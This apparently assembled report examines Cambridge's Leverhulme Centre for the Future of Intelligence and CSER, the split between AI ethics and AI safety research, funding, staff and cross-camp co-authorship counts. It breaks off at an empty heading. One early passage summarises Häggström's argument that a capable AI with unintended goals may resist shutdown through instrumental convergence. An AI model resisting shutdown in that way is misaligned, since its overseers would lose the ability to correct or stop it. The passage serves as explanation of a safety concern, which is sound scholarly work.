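# Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

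## The two camps and the two Cambridge centres

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at the University of Cambridge studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Some of its staff work on present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, and others on extreme risks from much more powerful future systems. Elsewhere these subjects mostly belong to two separate research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, which publish in different places and have at times quarrelled in public. CFI also runs a joint programme on AI with an older Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The two centres are a rare case of both communities working closely alongside each other for a decade.

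### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use or close to it, such as bias, surveillance and loss of accountability. A typical question is whether software that screens job applicants treats them fairly, and who is accountable if it does not. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing severe or catastrophic harm. A typical safety question is whether engineers could still correct or switch off a system that outperforms people at most tasks and has goals they did not intend. Many safety researchers regard losing control of such a system as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

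Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out the reasoning behind the safety question in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that people can in principle build a machine far superior to themselves in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop other goals and put those ahead of human welfare. The worry about the off switch comes from a further premise, instrumental convergence, which holds that staying in operation helps a system reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. A sufficiently capable system therefore has a reason to resist shutdown. The ethics topics Häggström lists are more familiar (bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, the energy that AI systems consume), and he considers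 the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) see a deeper difference in how each camp diagnoses failure. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, where the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. Ethics researchers look at the social system around the machine and ask whose values the objective represents. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants exactly as the employer wishes. A safety researcher might find no fault in it, while an ethics researcher would ask whether the employer's wishes are fair to the applicants.

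The camps also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues turned such worries into five technical problems. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about and whom they serve. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI ethics gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible and documented harm. Two conferences then became prominent, AIES on AI, ethics and society and FAccT on fairness, accountability and transparency.

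Writers often describe the divide as one between near-term and long-term concerns. In October 2016, the month CFI opened, Baum (2016), a columnist for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described two groups. One wanted action against superintelligent computers even if these were decades or centuries away. The other dismissed that fear as speculative and preferred to deal with existing and near-future AI. Baum cited Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who had called superintelligence a distraction from the real problems of AI today. The labels made sense at the time, since biased software was already in use and superintelligence did not exist.

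The terms "near-term" and "long-term" make less sense now. Häggström points out that as late as 2021, estimates of the time left before AI could rival human control tended to be in decades, but by 2024 many were under ten years. He proposes dropping the terms. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of Cambridge, had questioned them in 2019 on other grounds. They survive as names for what the ethics camp and the safety camp care about, and are best treated only as names.

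### CSER and CFI

The University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER in 2012. In its account, the centre began when Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, met Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype, by chance. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former President of the Royal Society who had written a book on catastrophic risk. The three proposed a centre to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks, among them biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, along with extreme climate change. A donation from Tallinn funded its start, according to the university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, but he gave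 this as a reason for the centre, because a real risk grows if serious researchers avoid it for sounding silly. Even then he spoke of technological risks "in both the near and far future".

CFI grew out of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) but was never a department of it. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (December 2015), CSER reported that the proposal had taken shape at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, and that CFI would be "a stand-alone centre" working extensively with CSER. CSER studies catastrophic risks, including those from AI, while CFI studies AI more broadly.

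People linked the two from the beginning. Price co-founded CSER and then directed CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER in its first years and, as his Centre for the Study of Existential Risk profile records, helped to develop CFI in 2015. He now leads AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which the University of Cambridge describes as a collaboration between the two centres. The main dates are these:

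- 2012: Price, Rees and Tallinn propose CSER.
- 2013–2015: Ó hÉigeartaigh, as founding Executive Director, sets up CSER with its founders.
- December 2015: Cambridge announces CFI.
- July 2016: Cave joins CFI as its Executive Director.
- October 2016: CFI opens, with Price as Academic Director.
- 2021: Price's term at CFI ends. Ó hÉigeartaigh becomes Acting Director of CSER and stays in that post until 2023.
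- 2022: CFI wins nearly €2 million from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, for work on AI and inequality.
- November 2023: CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI become parts of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH).
- 2026: Rachel Adams is CFI's Executive Director and Cave its Academic Director; Sonja Amadae directs CSER.

### The people

- Huw Price, philosopher, co-founded CSER and was CFI's Academic Director from 2016 to 2021.
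- Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, has helped to run CFI since 2016 and co-directs ITH.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution, was CSER's founding Executive Director and directs AI:FAR, as *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, records.
- Jess Whittlestone was a Senior Research Fellow at CFI from 2018 to 2021 and belonged to AI:FAR.
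- Kanta Dihal co-led the Mercator project at CFI and studied whose voices shape public visions of a future with AI.
- Eleanor Drage, of CFI, works on AI in recruitment.
- Kerry McInerney, who published earlier as Kerry Mackereth, studies anti-Asian racism and AI at CFI, and presents a podcast on feminism and technology with Drage.
- Haydn Belfield is a Research Fellow at CFI and a member of AI:FAR.
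- Shahar Avin is an Assistant Research Professor at CSER.
- José Hernández-Orallo is a Senior Research Fellow at CFI and a member of AI:FAR.
- Rachel Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance and is CFI's Executive Director.

A name on a programme page is weak evidence of which camp a person belongs to, since CFI's page for *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists Drage, McInerney and Cave beside Belfield and Whittlestone. The subject of a person's research is a better guide. Drage's and McInerney's projects, described in the 2022 announcement *Cambridge awarded €1.9m to stop AI undermining ‘core human values’*, are plainly AI ethics. Cave is harder to place because he is responsible for the whole of CFI.

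### What would count as collaboration

The Institute for Technology and Humanity states on its website that "by co-locating these Centres, the Institute fosters collaboration". This is a causal claim, and checking it requires examining the co-location and the collaboration separately.

- Co-location means that groups share a building, an institute, a name or a funder. An address, an organisation chart or a grant letter is enough to establish it, and none of these tells anyone what research the groups do.
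- Parallel tracks are groups that share such things and still do separate work. The signs are author lists that do not mix, and projects that would have gone ahead unchanged if the other group had not existed.
- Collaboration is joint work in which each side changes what the other asks, does or concludes. The signs are joint papers and grants whose questions neither group would have posed alone, or a researcher who revises a position because of a colleague's argument.

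The easiest sign of collaboration to count is the cross-camp paper, a publication with at least one author from CFI's ethics programmes and one from AI:FAR or CSER. It is an imperfect sign, because two authors can each write half a paper without learning from one another, and a conversation can change someone's mind without producing a paper. Public disagreement is not clear evidence of separation either, because people who argue in print have at least read each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways for the camps to deal with their tensions, namely radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Parallel tracks are closest to compartmentalised coexistence, and collaboration is closest to critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour.

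Roytburg and Miller applied the co-authorship test to the wider field. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They labelled each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords that matched. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people with the same label. Safety authors were also further from ethics authors in the co-authorship network than chance would predict. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random.

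The separation is real, but it is less stark in Roytburg and Miller's data than their word "schism" suggests. They label 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, just over half, as mixed. They also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few brokers, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of that concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship rather than from the divide. The corpus also leaves out journals, where philosophers and social scientists publish much of their work. The 83.1% figure is therefore rough background for Cambridge and cannot serve as a benchmark.

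### Three senses in which the divide could be forced

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) called the recent polarisation between short-term and long-term concerns "wholly unnecessary". Many people also feel that something other than the subject itself keeps the camps apart. This complaint can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One possible claim is that the two camps' questions are not really distinct. In Baum's early example, society wants a drone that attacks terrorists not to kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades shares not to attack people. In both cases the technical problem is to avoid a harmful side effect of the assigned goal. Roytburg and Miller pair the ethics camp's work on transparency with the safety camp's work on interpretability, since both try to make opaque models understandable. But the questions can differ even when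 the techniques are the same. A tool may help an auditor find bias and an engineer find deception without settling who should decide what the system is for. If a shared centre produced one paper that answered a question from each camp, and needed both to do so, it would show that the questions can overlap. A lack of such papers would show little, because the staff may never have tried to write one.

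On another reading, funders, conferences and personal networks sort people into camps whatever they think. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate venues, funding streams and departments, but they measured co-authorship, not money or hiring, so the cause is their interpretation. Cambridge is a better test of this claim than of the other two, because CFI placed both kinds of researcher under one core grant and one leadership. If sorting is what keeps them apart, cross-camp work should be more common there than elsewhere. Some sorting continued, though, because the 2022 ethics project had its own German funder, CSER had Tallinn's donation, and researchers still chose where to publish. Recruitment could also affect the result, since people who take a job at a mixed centre may already have been willing to work across the divide.

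The remaining sense concerns rivalry over public attention and policy. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money and political effort away from people whom AI systems are harming now. Häggström notes that this assumes a fixed amount of attention, whereas alarm about one kind of risk may increase attention to both. He also found that calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though his own allegiance may have influenced this observation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the argument in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with more than 10,000 participants according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who read warnings of catastrophe remained just as worried about present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*,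 Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) also judged the distraction argument largely unsupported.

These findings concern what individuals worry about and, in the review by Swoboda and colleagues, what legislators take up. Whether funders and regulators shift their priorities is a separate question, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open. A research centre can contribute little here, since the contest over priorities takes place in newspapers, ministries and foundations. Cambridge can show, more narrowly, whether people who share a corridor and a funder still describe each other's work as a distraction.

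## What the founding documents, posts and grants show

Three organisations announced CFI on 3 December 2015: the University of Cambridge, CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. All three used the same press release but introduced it differently. In the release, the University of Cambridge (2015) told the general public that the Leverhulme Trust had granted £10 million for a centre to study the opportunities and challenges of AI, "both short and long term". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who had developed the proposal while he ran CSER, told FLI's readers in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the centre would have the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". Its remit would be broader than that of CSER, which focused on catastrophic risk and superintelligence.

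The plan included little about short-term challenges. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave one example, lethal autonomous weapons. In the press release he added "different kinds of intelligence" and the responsible development of technology. Neither he nor the university mentioned bias, discrimination or surveillance, which are now standard subjects of AI ethics. He said that the centre would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda", which came out of a conference that FLI held in January 2015, and he credited FLI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with pioneering the field. These texts are announcements written for an audience, but a founder who wanted to stress the harms of existing systems had three chances to do so on the same day.

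The founders came mostly from the safety side. Huw Price had co-founded CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran it. Each of the three partner universities had a spoke, a group led by a well-known academic. Nick Bostrom led the Oxford spoke. He directed FHI and had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more capable than people could end humanity's prospects. Stuart Russell, who led the Berkeley spoke, suggested that the arrival of human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history". Murray Shanahan, at Imperial College London, and Zoubin Ghahramani, the Cambridge engineer who became Price's deputy, are harder to place. Both were AI researchers, and in the press release Ghahramani spoke about the rapid progress of machine learning without mentioning catastrophe. None of the six was known for studying the harms of AI systems in use.

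CFI did not begin as a merger of the ethics and safety camps. AI ethics was not very organised in 2015, since the conferences AIES and FAccT first met in 2018. The humanities had a place from the start through CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre. Price said the proposal could not have succeeded without its "vision and expertise". The choice of Stephen Cave as Executive Director also widened the centre. Cave, whom the university introduced in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016), came from the Foreign Office and had a doctorate in philosophy and a book on immortality. He had not worked at FHI or CSER, and his first task was to set up the centre before it opened that October. Research on present harms therefore developed in a centre that safety researchers had proposed and a philosopher and former diplomat ran. A founding decision to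 exclude ethics researchers cannot explain any later distance between the two sides.

### From ten projects to five programmes

CFI first organised its research in small teams. Price, writing for the newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association while he was Academic Director, counted ten projects. Each had an academic leader, most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and most spanned more than one institution or had outside partners. One project studied how to align AI reliably with human values, a central problem of AI safety. Others dealt with fair, trustworthy and interpretable machine learning, with AI and democracy, and with the narratives people bring to thinking about AI. Price wrote that the projects were also meant to draw researchers from many fields into one community.

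At that stage the camps did not define the structure. A researcher on fairness and a researcher on value alignment worked in different projects, but so did a researcher on democracy and a researcher on narratives. CFI later grouped its work into five programmes, which are easier to sort:

| Programme | Stated subject | Nearest camp |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | The nature of intelligence in machines, humans and other animals | Neither |
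| AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) | How the long-term development of AI can be safe and beneficial | Safety |
| AI: Narratives and Justice | The cultural contexts of AI and their consequences for diversity and justice | Ethics |
| AI: Trust and Society | The impact of AI on society today, including fairness, accountability and democracy | Ethics |
| AI: Innovation & Praxis | Tools, methods and practices for making beneficial AI, and AI in creative work | Mostly ethics |

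Judging by subject, Trust and Society grew out of the projects on fairness and democracy, Narratives and Justice out of the project on narratives, and AI:FAR out of the early safety interests. One project on Ó hÉigeartaigh's CFI profile concerned how technologists and policymakers could build a culture of safety in industry, and its description cites the open letter from Puerto Rico. "Governance, ethics and responsible innovation" is now one of AI:FAR's themes.

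Three of the five programmes lean towards ethics and one towards safety, a very different balance from that of the 2015 announcements. The programmes may differ greatly in size, and CFI gives no budgets alongside its aims. But the grouping probably made the divide easier to see. The ten small projects had scattered the two camps among many subjects, whereas the programmes gathered most of the safety work under one director and most of the work on justice under others. Someone joining CFI after the change would have worked on one side or the other, with separate colleagues and meetings. This is an inference from the structure, and a researcher could belong to more than one programme.

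The labels are also looser than they appear in the table. CFI describes AI:FAR as covering safety and security problems that already exist, and it calls for governance that makes AI beneficial "in the near and long-term". Sorting strictly by date would put half of AI:FAR's agenda alongside Trust and Society, the programme that CFI ties most firmly to the present.

### AI:FAR and its list of members

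AI:FAR, a joint programme of CFI and CSER, mainly connects safety researchers at the two centres. The University of Cambridge gives the programme three aims: to understand which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, to recommend ways of steering those effects, and to put the recommendations into practice with governments, industry and civil society. The past work it cites includes overlooked risk scenarios, malicious uses of AI, and advice to British, European and United Nations bodies on "AI ethics, safety, and long-term impacts". The divide between ethics and safety runs inside CFI, between AI:FAR and programmes such as Narratives and Justice, so a joint programme with CSER does not by itself connect the two sides.

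Jess Whittlestone's project at the two centres is the best example of how AI:FAR narrowed the divide from the safety side. According to the University of Cambridge, she asked in what scenarios "intermediate" advances, short of human-level AI, might have extreme and lasting effects on society, and what people could do about them today. She planned to combine technical expertise with broad participation by people with a stake in the outcome. Her question fits neither extreme of the divide, because it concerns systems that could arrive fairly soon and harms that could be permanent. Safety researchers nevertheless set the project themselves, and its funders and partners did not need there to be an ethics programme.

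Some people held posts on more than one side:

- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR and is also CFI's Associate Director for Research Strategy, so the head of the safety programme has a say in the plans of the whole centre.
- Kerry McInerney, from the ethics side, co-chairs a project on global politics with Haydn Belfield of AI:FAR.
- Stephen Cave has led CFI, appears among AI:FAR's members and co-directs ITH.

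Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also linked CSER to CFI, but both came from the safety side, so their posts are evidence of a link between the centres and only indirectly of one between ethics and safety. The cases of McInerney and Cave are better evidence of the second link. Cave, for example, was responsible for CFI's ethics programmes and its safety programme at the same time.

CFI's website lists fourteen members of AI:FAR, from both the ethics and safety camps. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the programme's director. John Burden and Henry Shevlin are each called Programme Co-Director, but the title does not name a programme and need not refer to AI:FAR. Drage's and McInerney's titles, Senior Research Fellow and Student Advisor, are posts in CFI as a whole. Whittlestone, who has left, is still listed with the dates 2018–2021, and two others are Associate Fellows, a title that usually means a loose affiliation.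 CFI evidently used the list for everyone with a past or present connection to the programme, not for a team that AI:FAR employed.

McInerney's connection to AI:FAR is plain, since her project with Belfield belongs to both AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice. No other project on the page explains Drage's inclusion in the same way. She may be listed because she is interested in AI:FAR's subjects, because of a supervision arrangement, or because an administrator listed colleagues who came to meetings. Without a paper or project to go with it, her listing is not enough to establish collaboration. The list does show that CFI's ethics researchers did not all refuse to be named on a page about long-term safety.

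### Who paid for what

The Leverhulme grant was worth £10 million over ten years and had to support research at four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts in Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial and elsewhere. Researchers studying fairness and those studying catastrophe both depended on it. The Leverhulme Trust belongs to neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp, and its call for "bold, disruptive thinking" did not commit CFI to a particular view of which risks mattered most.

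Other grants were for particular subjects. A 2022 grant from Stiftung Mercator paid for *Desirable Digitalisation*, a project on AI and inequality whose main partner is the University of Bonn. On the safety side, a donation from Jaan Tallinn had helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER noted in 2015 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The money came from FLI's grants programme for AI safety, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million.

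CFI and the university describe AI:FAR's aims and partners but do not name its funders or say how much money it received. The Leverhulme grant presumably paid for some of the programme, because AI:FAR is part of CFI, and CSER's donors may have paid for the rest. Without figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much of Cambridge's safety research was paid for by shared funding and how much by money that only safety researchers could have won.

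These grants do suggest how funders could have kept the programmes apart without intending to. The Mercator grant gave Cambridge's ethics researchers colleagues in Bonn, and the FLI grant gave its safety researchers colleagues in Oxford. Each paid one camp to work with similar people at another university, and neither gave the two camps a reason to work with each other. A researcher with deadlines on a project about inequality, and partners abroad who expect results, has less time for a question about superintelligence, even if she is friendly with the person who studies it.

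Separate funding cannot be the original cause, however. CFI had already divided its work into projects with their own leaders and staff when Price described it, and he was Academic Director only until 2021, the year before the Mercator grant. Money for ethics research may also have supported a member of the safety programme. AI:FAR's members include Apolline Taillandier, a research fellow of both CFI and the University of Bonn, whose shared post may have come out of the Mercator project, as the title suggests. Funders probably reinforced the separation at CFI, but there is no sign that they required it.

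FHI's finances illustrate how much a funder can matter. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), an insider's history, describes early years with only three salaried researchers besides the director. Members wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills because ordinary academic funders would not support the questions they cared about most. The Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research at Oxford, provided 60% of the institute's money from 2005 to 2016. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that shared FHI's concern with extreme risks, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was larger than CFI's entire ten-year award. FHI expanded in the directions its members preferred and reached about 40 staff.

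A funder that shared FHI's priorities thus gave it the freedom to pursue them further. CFI had less money, from a funder that took no side, and had to house people who disagreed about what was important. The Leverhulme model looks better for getting the camps to mix, but the grant doesn't show that they did, since it could just as well have paid for two groups that left each other alone.

### The institute of 2023 and the change of directors

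When Cambridge combined CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) into ITH in November 2023, the collaboration it had in mind was mostly between the sciences and the humanities. In the university's launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Anna Korhonen, who directed CHIA, said the institute would bring together the people who develop AI and the people who investigate its implications. Cave spoke of the push and pull between engineering and ethics, which the university now had "under one umbrella". Nobody in the announcement mentioned a gap between AI ethics and AI safety, although the public quarrel between the two camps was at its height that year.

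The leaders may have omitted the divide because they saw no quarrel inside Cambridge, or because they preferred not to mention one at a launch. Dorian Peters, then an Associate Director of CFI, came closest to discussing the subject. She said academia could be "riddled with tribalism" but that she did not find this at CFI, where colleagues respected one another's methods, and she hoped the institute would "almost model a kind of productive pluralism". Peters was a designer who worked on wellbeing and had seen other workplaces, so her comparison has some value. But colleagues can respect one another's methods without ever using them, and a university does not choose launch speakers to criticise it.

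The university also announced research strands on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuses of generative AI and the development of emotion-enhanced AI. Misuse is the most promising of these for joint work between the ethics and safety camps, because a fake image that humiliates someone and a chatbot that helps a poisoner are both misuses of the same kind of system. Matthew Connelly, the historian who had arrived that summer to direct CSER, wanted to use machine learning on declassified documents and said secrecy was a risk. He was more interested in nuclear war than in AI. CSER also covers pandemics, climate change and volcanoes, so joining the centres did not bring CFI's ethics researchers next to a centre devoted to AI safety.

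Since then the centres have shared services more than staff. One institute manager, Rachel Burgess, looks after all three. They share an address in Mill Lane and a website, on which ITH still gives each centre its own purpose. In 2026 its directory of academic staff, *People*, lists one centre for each of the first fifteen people in alphabetical order: eight at CFI, five at CHIA and two at CSER. Only Cave and Korhonen have a second post, as co-directors of the institute, and neither comes from CSER. Academics can still work with people in other centres, but the institute could have created a joint post for research on both catastrophic and everyday harms, and none of these fifteen people holds one.

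CFI's leadership has moved away from the background of founders such as Price, who had co-founded CSER. ITH announced Rachel Adams's appointment as Executive Director in *Dr Rachel Adams*. She runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable approaches to AI, and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about global inequality. She also co-led the drafting of the African Union's continental AI strategy, according to *Rachel Adams*, a profile by Globethics, an ethics organisation she advises. Her work belongs to the ethics side, and she has argued her views in public.

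The appointment fits the shift from the safety-minded plan of 2015 to a centre in which most programmes lean towards ethics. "Takeover" may be too strong a word, since Ó hÉigeartaigh kept a post in CFI's leadership and AI:FAR remained one of its programmes. When she joined, Adams praised CFI's research on the "societal impacts and implications of AI", a phrase broad enough to cover all of the centre's researchers.

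### The Oxford spoke and the end of FHI

Oxford, one of the founding partners, is missing from CFI's recent descriptions. In a job advertisement that closed on 26 February 2023, CFI still named Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley as partners. *About the project* names spokes at Imperial and Berkeley only, as does the university's fundraising page for CFI. CSaP, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, still names the Oxford Martin School. Web pages go out of date, so the change can be dated only roughly, to some time after the advertisement.

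FHI, Bostrom's institute, closed on 16 April 2024. The closure and the loss of the Oxford spoke may well be connected, because Bostrom had led the spoke. Sandberg counts CFI among the initiatives that tied FHI to AI engineering and policy from 2016, but does not record when or why the tie ended. CFI has given no reason in its descriptions either. The closure alone may not fully explain the loss, because CFI's formal partner was the Oxford Martin School, which survived FHI and could have continued the partnership under someone else. Most likely, the partnership depended on Bostrom and his colleagues and gradually ended as FHI shrank, but this is a guess.

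The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shrank over several years, and in its closing statement it blamed "administrative headwinds". According to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. He describes a clash between a fast-moving institute and slow university rules, and reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The governance team, which had become FHI's largest, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased, and it does not include the faculty's reasons. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, also traced the closure to the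 faculty's decisions, but relied largely on FHI's statement and on Sandberg.

The comparison between FHI and CFI shows how much a centre depends on its host. FHI had plenty of money but no permission to hire. Cambridge placed its centres in the School of Arts and Humanities, and the Vice-Chancellor spoke at their institute's launch. The evidence does not support the conclusion that FHI closed because it had only one camp, or that CFI survived because it had both. Nobody in these accounts says that FHI closed because it neglected present harms, and CFI might have had the same trouble under the same faculty.

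Safety researchers at FHI and Cambridge also cooperated closely despite the distance. Sandberg calls CSER a "sibling" institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at FHI before he went to Cambridge. A photograph in the history shows Shahar Avin of CSER at an AI safety discussion in Oxford in January 2018. Belfield and Whittlestone of AI:FAR wrote a policy report with FHI's researchers in 2021. Although Oxford was two or three hours away by bus, Cambridge's safety researchers were in many ways closer to FHI than to the ethics projects of their own centre. When FHI closed, they lost a natural partner, which may have given them more reason to look for partners nearby, though many of FHI's people moved to other safety organisations.

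### What follows the ten-year grant

The Leverhulme grant was for ten years, which end in October 2026 if counted from CFI's opening, or ended earlier if counted from the award. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh named a lasting career path as one of the centre's most important aims and promised to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. The university now seeks support from philanthropic donors and companies on its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Neither that page nor CFI's own description names a successor to the grant.

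In early 2023 CFI advertised a new half-time post, initially for three years, to direct its growing master's programmes and develop a doctorate. By 2026 it had an associate professor in charge of its MPhil and an assistant professor in charge of admissions. A university can fund such posts from student fees, but it cannot do the same for a postdoctoral researcher whose grant has ended. Teaching also obliges people from different programmes to agree on what students should learn, and research grants seldom require that kind of agreement.

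CFI's research will depend more on who funds it. A donor worried about extinction and a foundation worried about discrimination can both support CFI, and each can ask that its gift go to the programme it prefers. AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice could then both prosper under one director, with less reason to plan together than they had in 2016. A new core grant not tied to a subject would avoid this, but few funders offer them.

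During the years of shared funding, the grant, the posts and the institute gave the two groups an opportunity to think together, and their leaders said at the launch that they hoped for something of the kind. Funding records don't show whether a colleague from the other camp ever changed a researcher's mind. The evidence for that has to come from what the researchers wrote.

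## Who wrote papers with whom

AI:FAR's public list of its output, *Academic papers*, covers papers, reports, policy submissions and essays from 2018 to 2024. It gives authors' names but not their programmes, so a rough count of cross-camp papers requires looking up the programmes on CFI's staff pages.

### The count

Anyone can repeat the count in four steps:

- Take the 92 entries under academic papers and reports. Leave out policy submissions and essays.
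- Delete four repeats (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming*, *Computing power*, *Frontier AI regulation* and a reprint of *Your Prompt is My Command*) and one undated manuscript. That leaves 87.
- Place each Cambridge author on the ethics side or the safety side, according to the programme the person belonged to when the paper came out. Ignore authors from elsewhere and CFI staff who belong to neither side.
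- Mark a paper as cross-camp if it has authors on both sides.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists Adrian Weller, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Yang Liu under Trust and Society, so they go on the ethics side. It lists Stephen Cave under both Trust and Society and AI:FAR. He also goes on the ethics side, because the Centre's page about him describes his research as mostly the philosophy and ethics of technology.

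Jess Whittlestone is harder to place. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021) she said that she had joined CFI in 2018 for a post in AI policy and had worked across CFI and CSER ever since. That alone would not put her on the ethics side, but Leverhulme CFI's *Jess Whittlestone* links her both to AI:FAR's themes and to a Trust and Society project on the ethical and social implications of algorithms. The count therefore has three versions. The first treats her as AI:FAR only. The second allows her to stand on either side, but still requires a second Cambridge author from the other side. The third ignores her, to find which papers would be cross-camp without her.

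| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and reports, without repeats | 45 | 42 |
| Cross-camp, Whittlestone as AI:FAR only | 7 (16%) | 0 |
| Cross-camp, Whittlestone on both sides | 11 (24%) | 0 |
| Cross-camp without Whittlestone | 5 (11%) | 0 |
| Whittlestone as AI:FAR only, with Weller's missing credits restored | 8 (18%) | 2 (5%) |

The seven cross-camp papers in the first version appeared between 2019 and 2021. The three from 2019 are an essay by Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on near-term and long-term concerns, a conference paper on ethical principles, and a research roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation. The two from 2020 are an article on cooperation between cultures and a collection of reflections in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The two from 2021 are an article in the *BMJ* on using AI against Covid-19 and one in *Science* on trustworthy AI development.

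The essay by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest case, since it has only two authors, one from each side. The collection of reflections and the article on cooperation are weaker evidence. The collection has many authors and appears to be a set of separate comments, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh may not have written any of it together. The article counts because Liu belongs to the Trust and Society programme, but that programme also has a project on decision theory, so its members are not necessarily ethicists.

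### Shortened author lists

The zeros for 2022–2024 are too low because AI:FAR shortened some author lists, usually with an ellipsis. It did this for five entries from the earlier period and twelve from the later one. At least three of the missing names are Weller's. He co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last row of the table counts these papers. Its figure of two for the later period is a minimum, because other shortened lists may omit another colleague.

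Even with these corrections, cross-camp papers fell from 18% of AI:FAR's papers and reports to about 5%. But only ten of the 87 were cross-camp. If those ten were scattered at random, two or fewer would land in the later period about 6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

The kind of joint paper also changed. Five of the seven early papers had two to five authors, few enough that each could have influenced the whole paper. The two later ones have about twenty authors each, from many institutions. Weller's name on them does not show that he discussed anything at length with AI:FAR's John Burden or Haydn Belfield, and it would be hard to argue from these papers that one side changed the other's mind.

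After 2021 AI:FAR seldom worked with the ethics programmes, but it did not write less with other people. In 2023 and 2024 its researchers contributed to a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which specialises in policy for advanced AI, and to another from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They also wrote about testing AI agents in Animal-AI, an environment for comparing machines with animals. That subject is close to CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, which belongs to neither the ethics nor the safety camp, so AI:FAR was able to work across programme boundaries.

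### How much depends on Whittlestone

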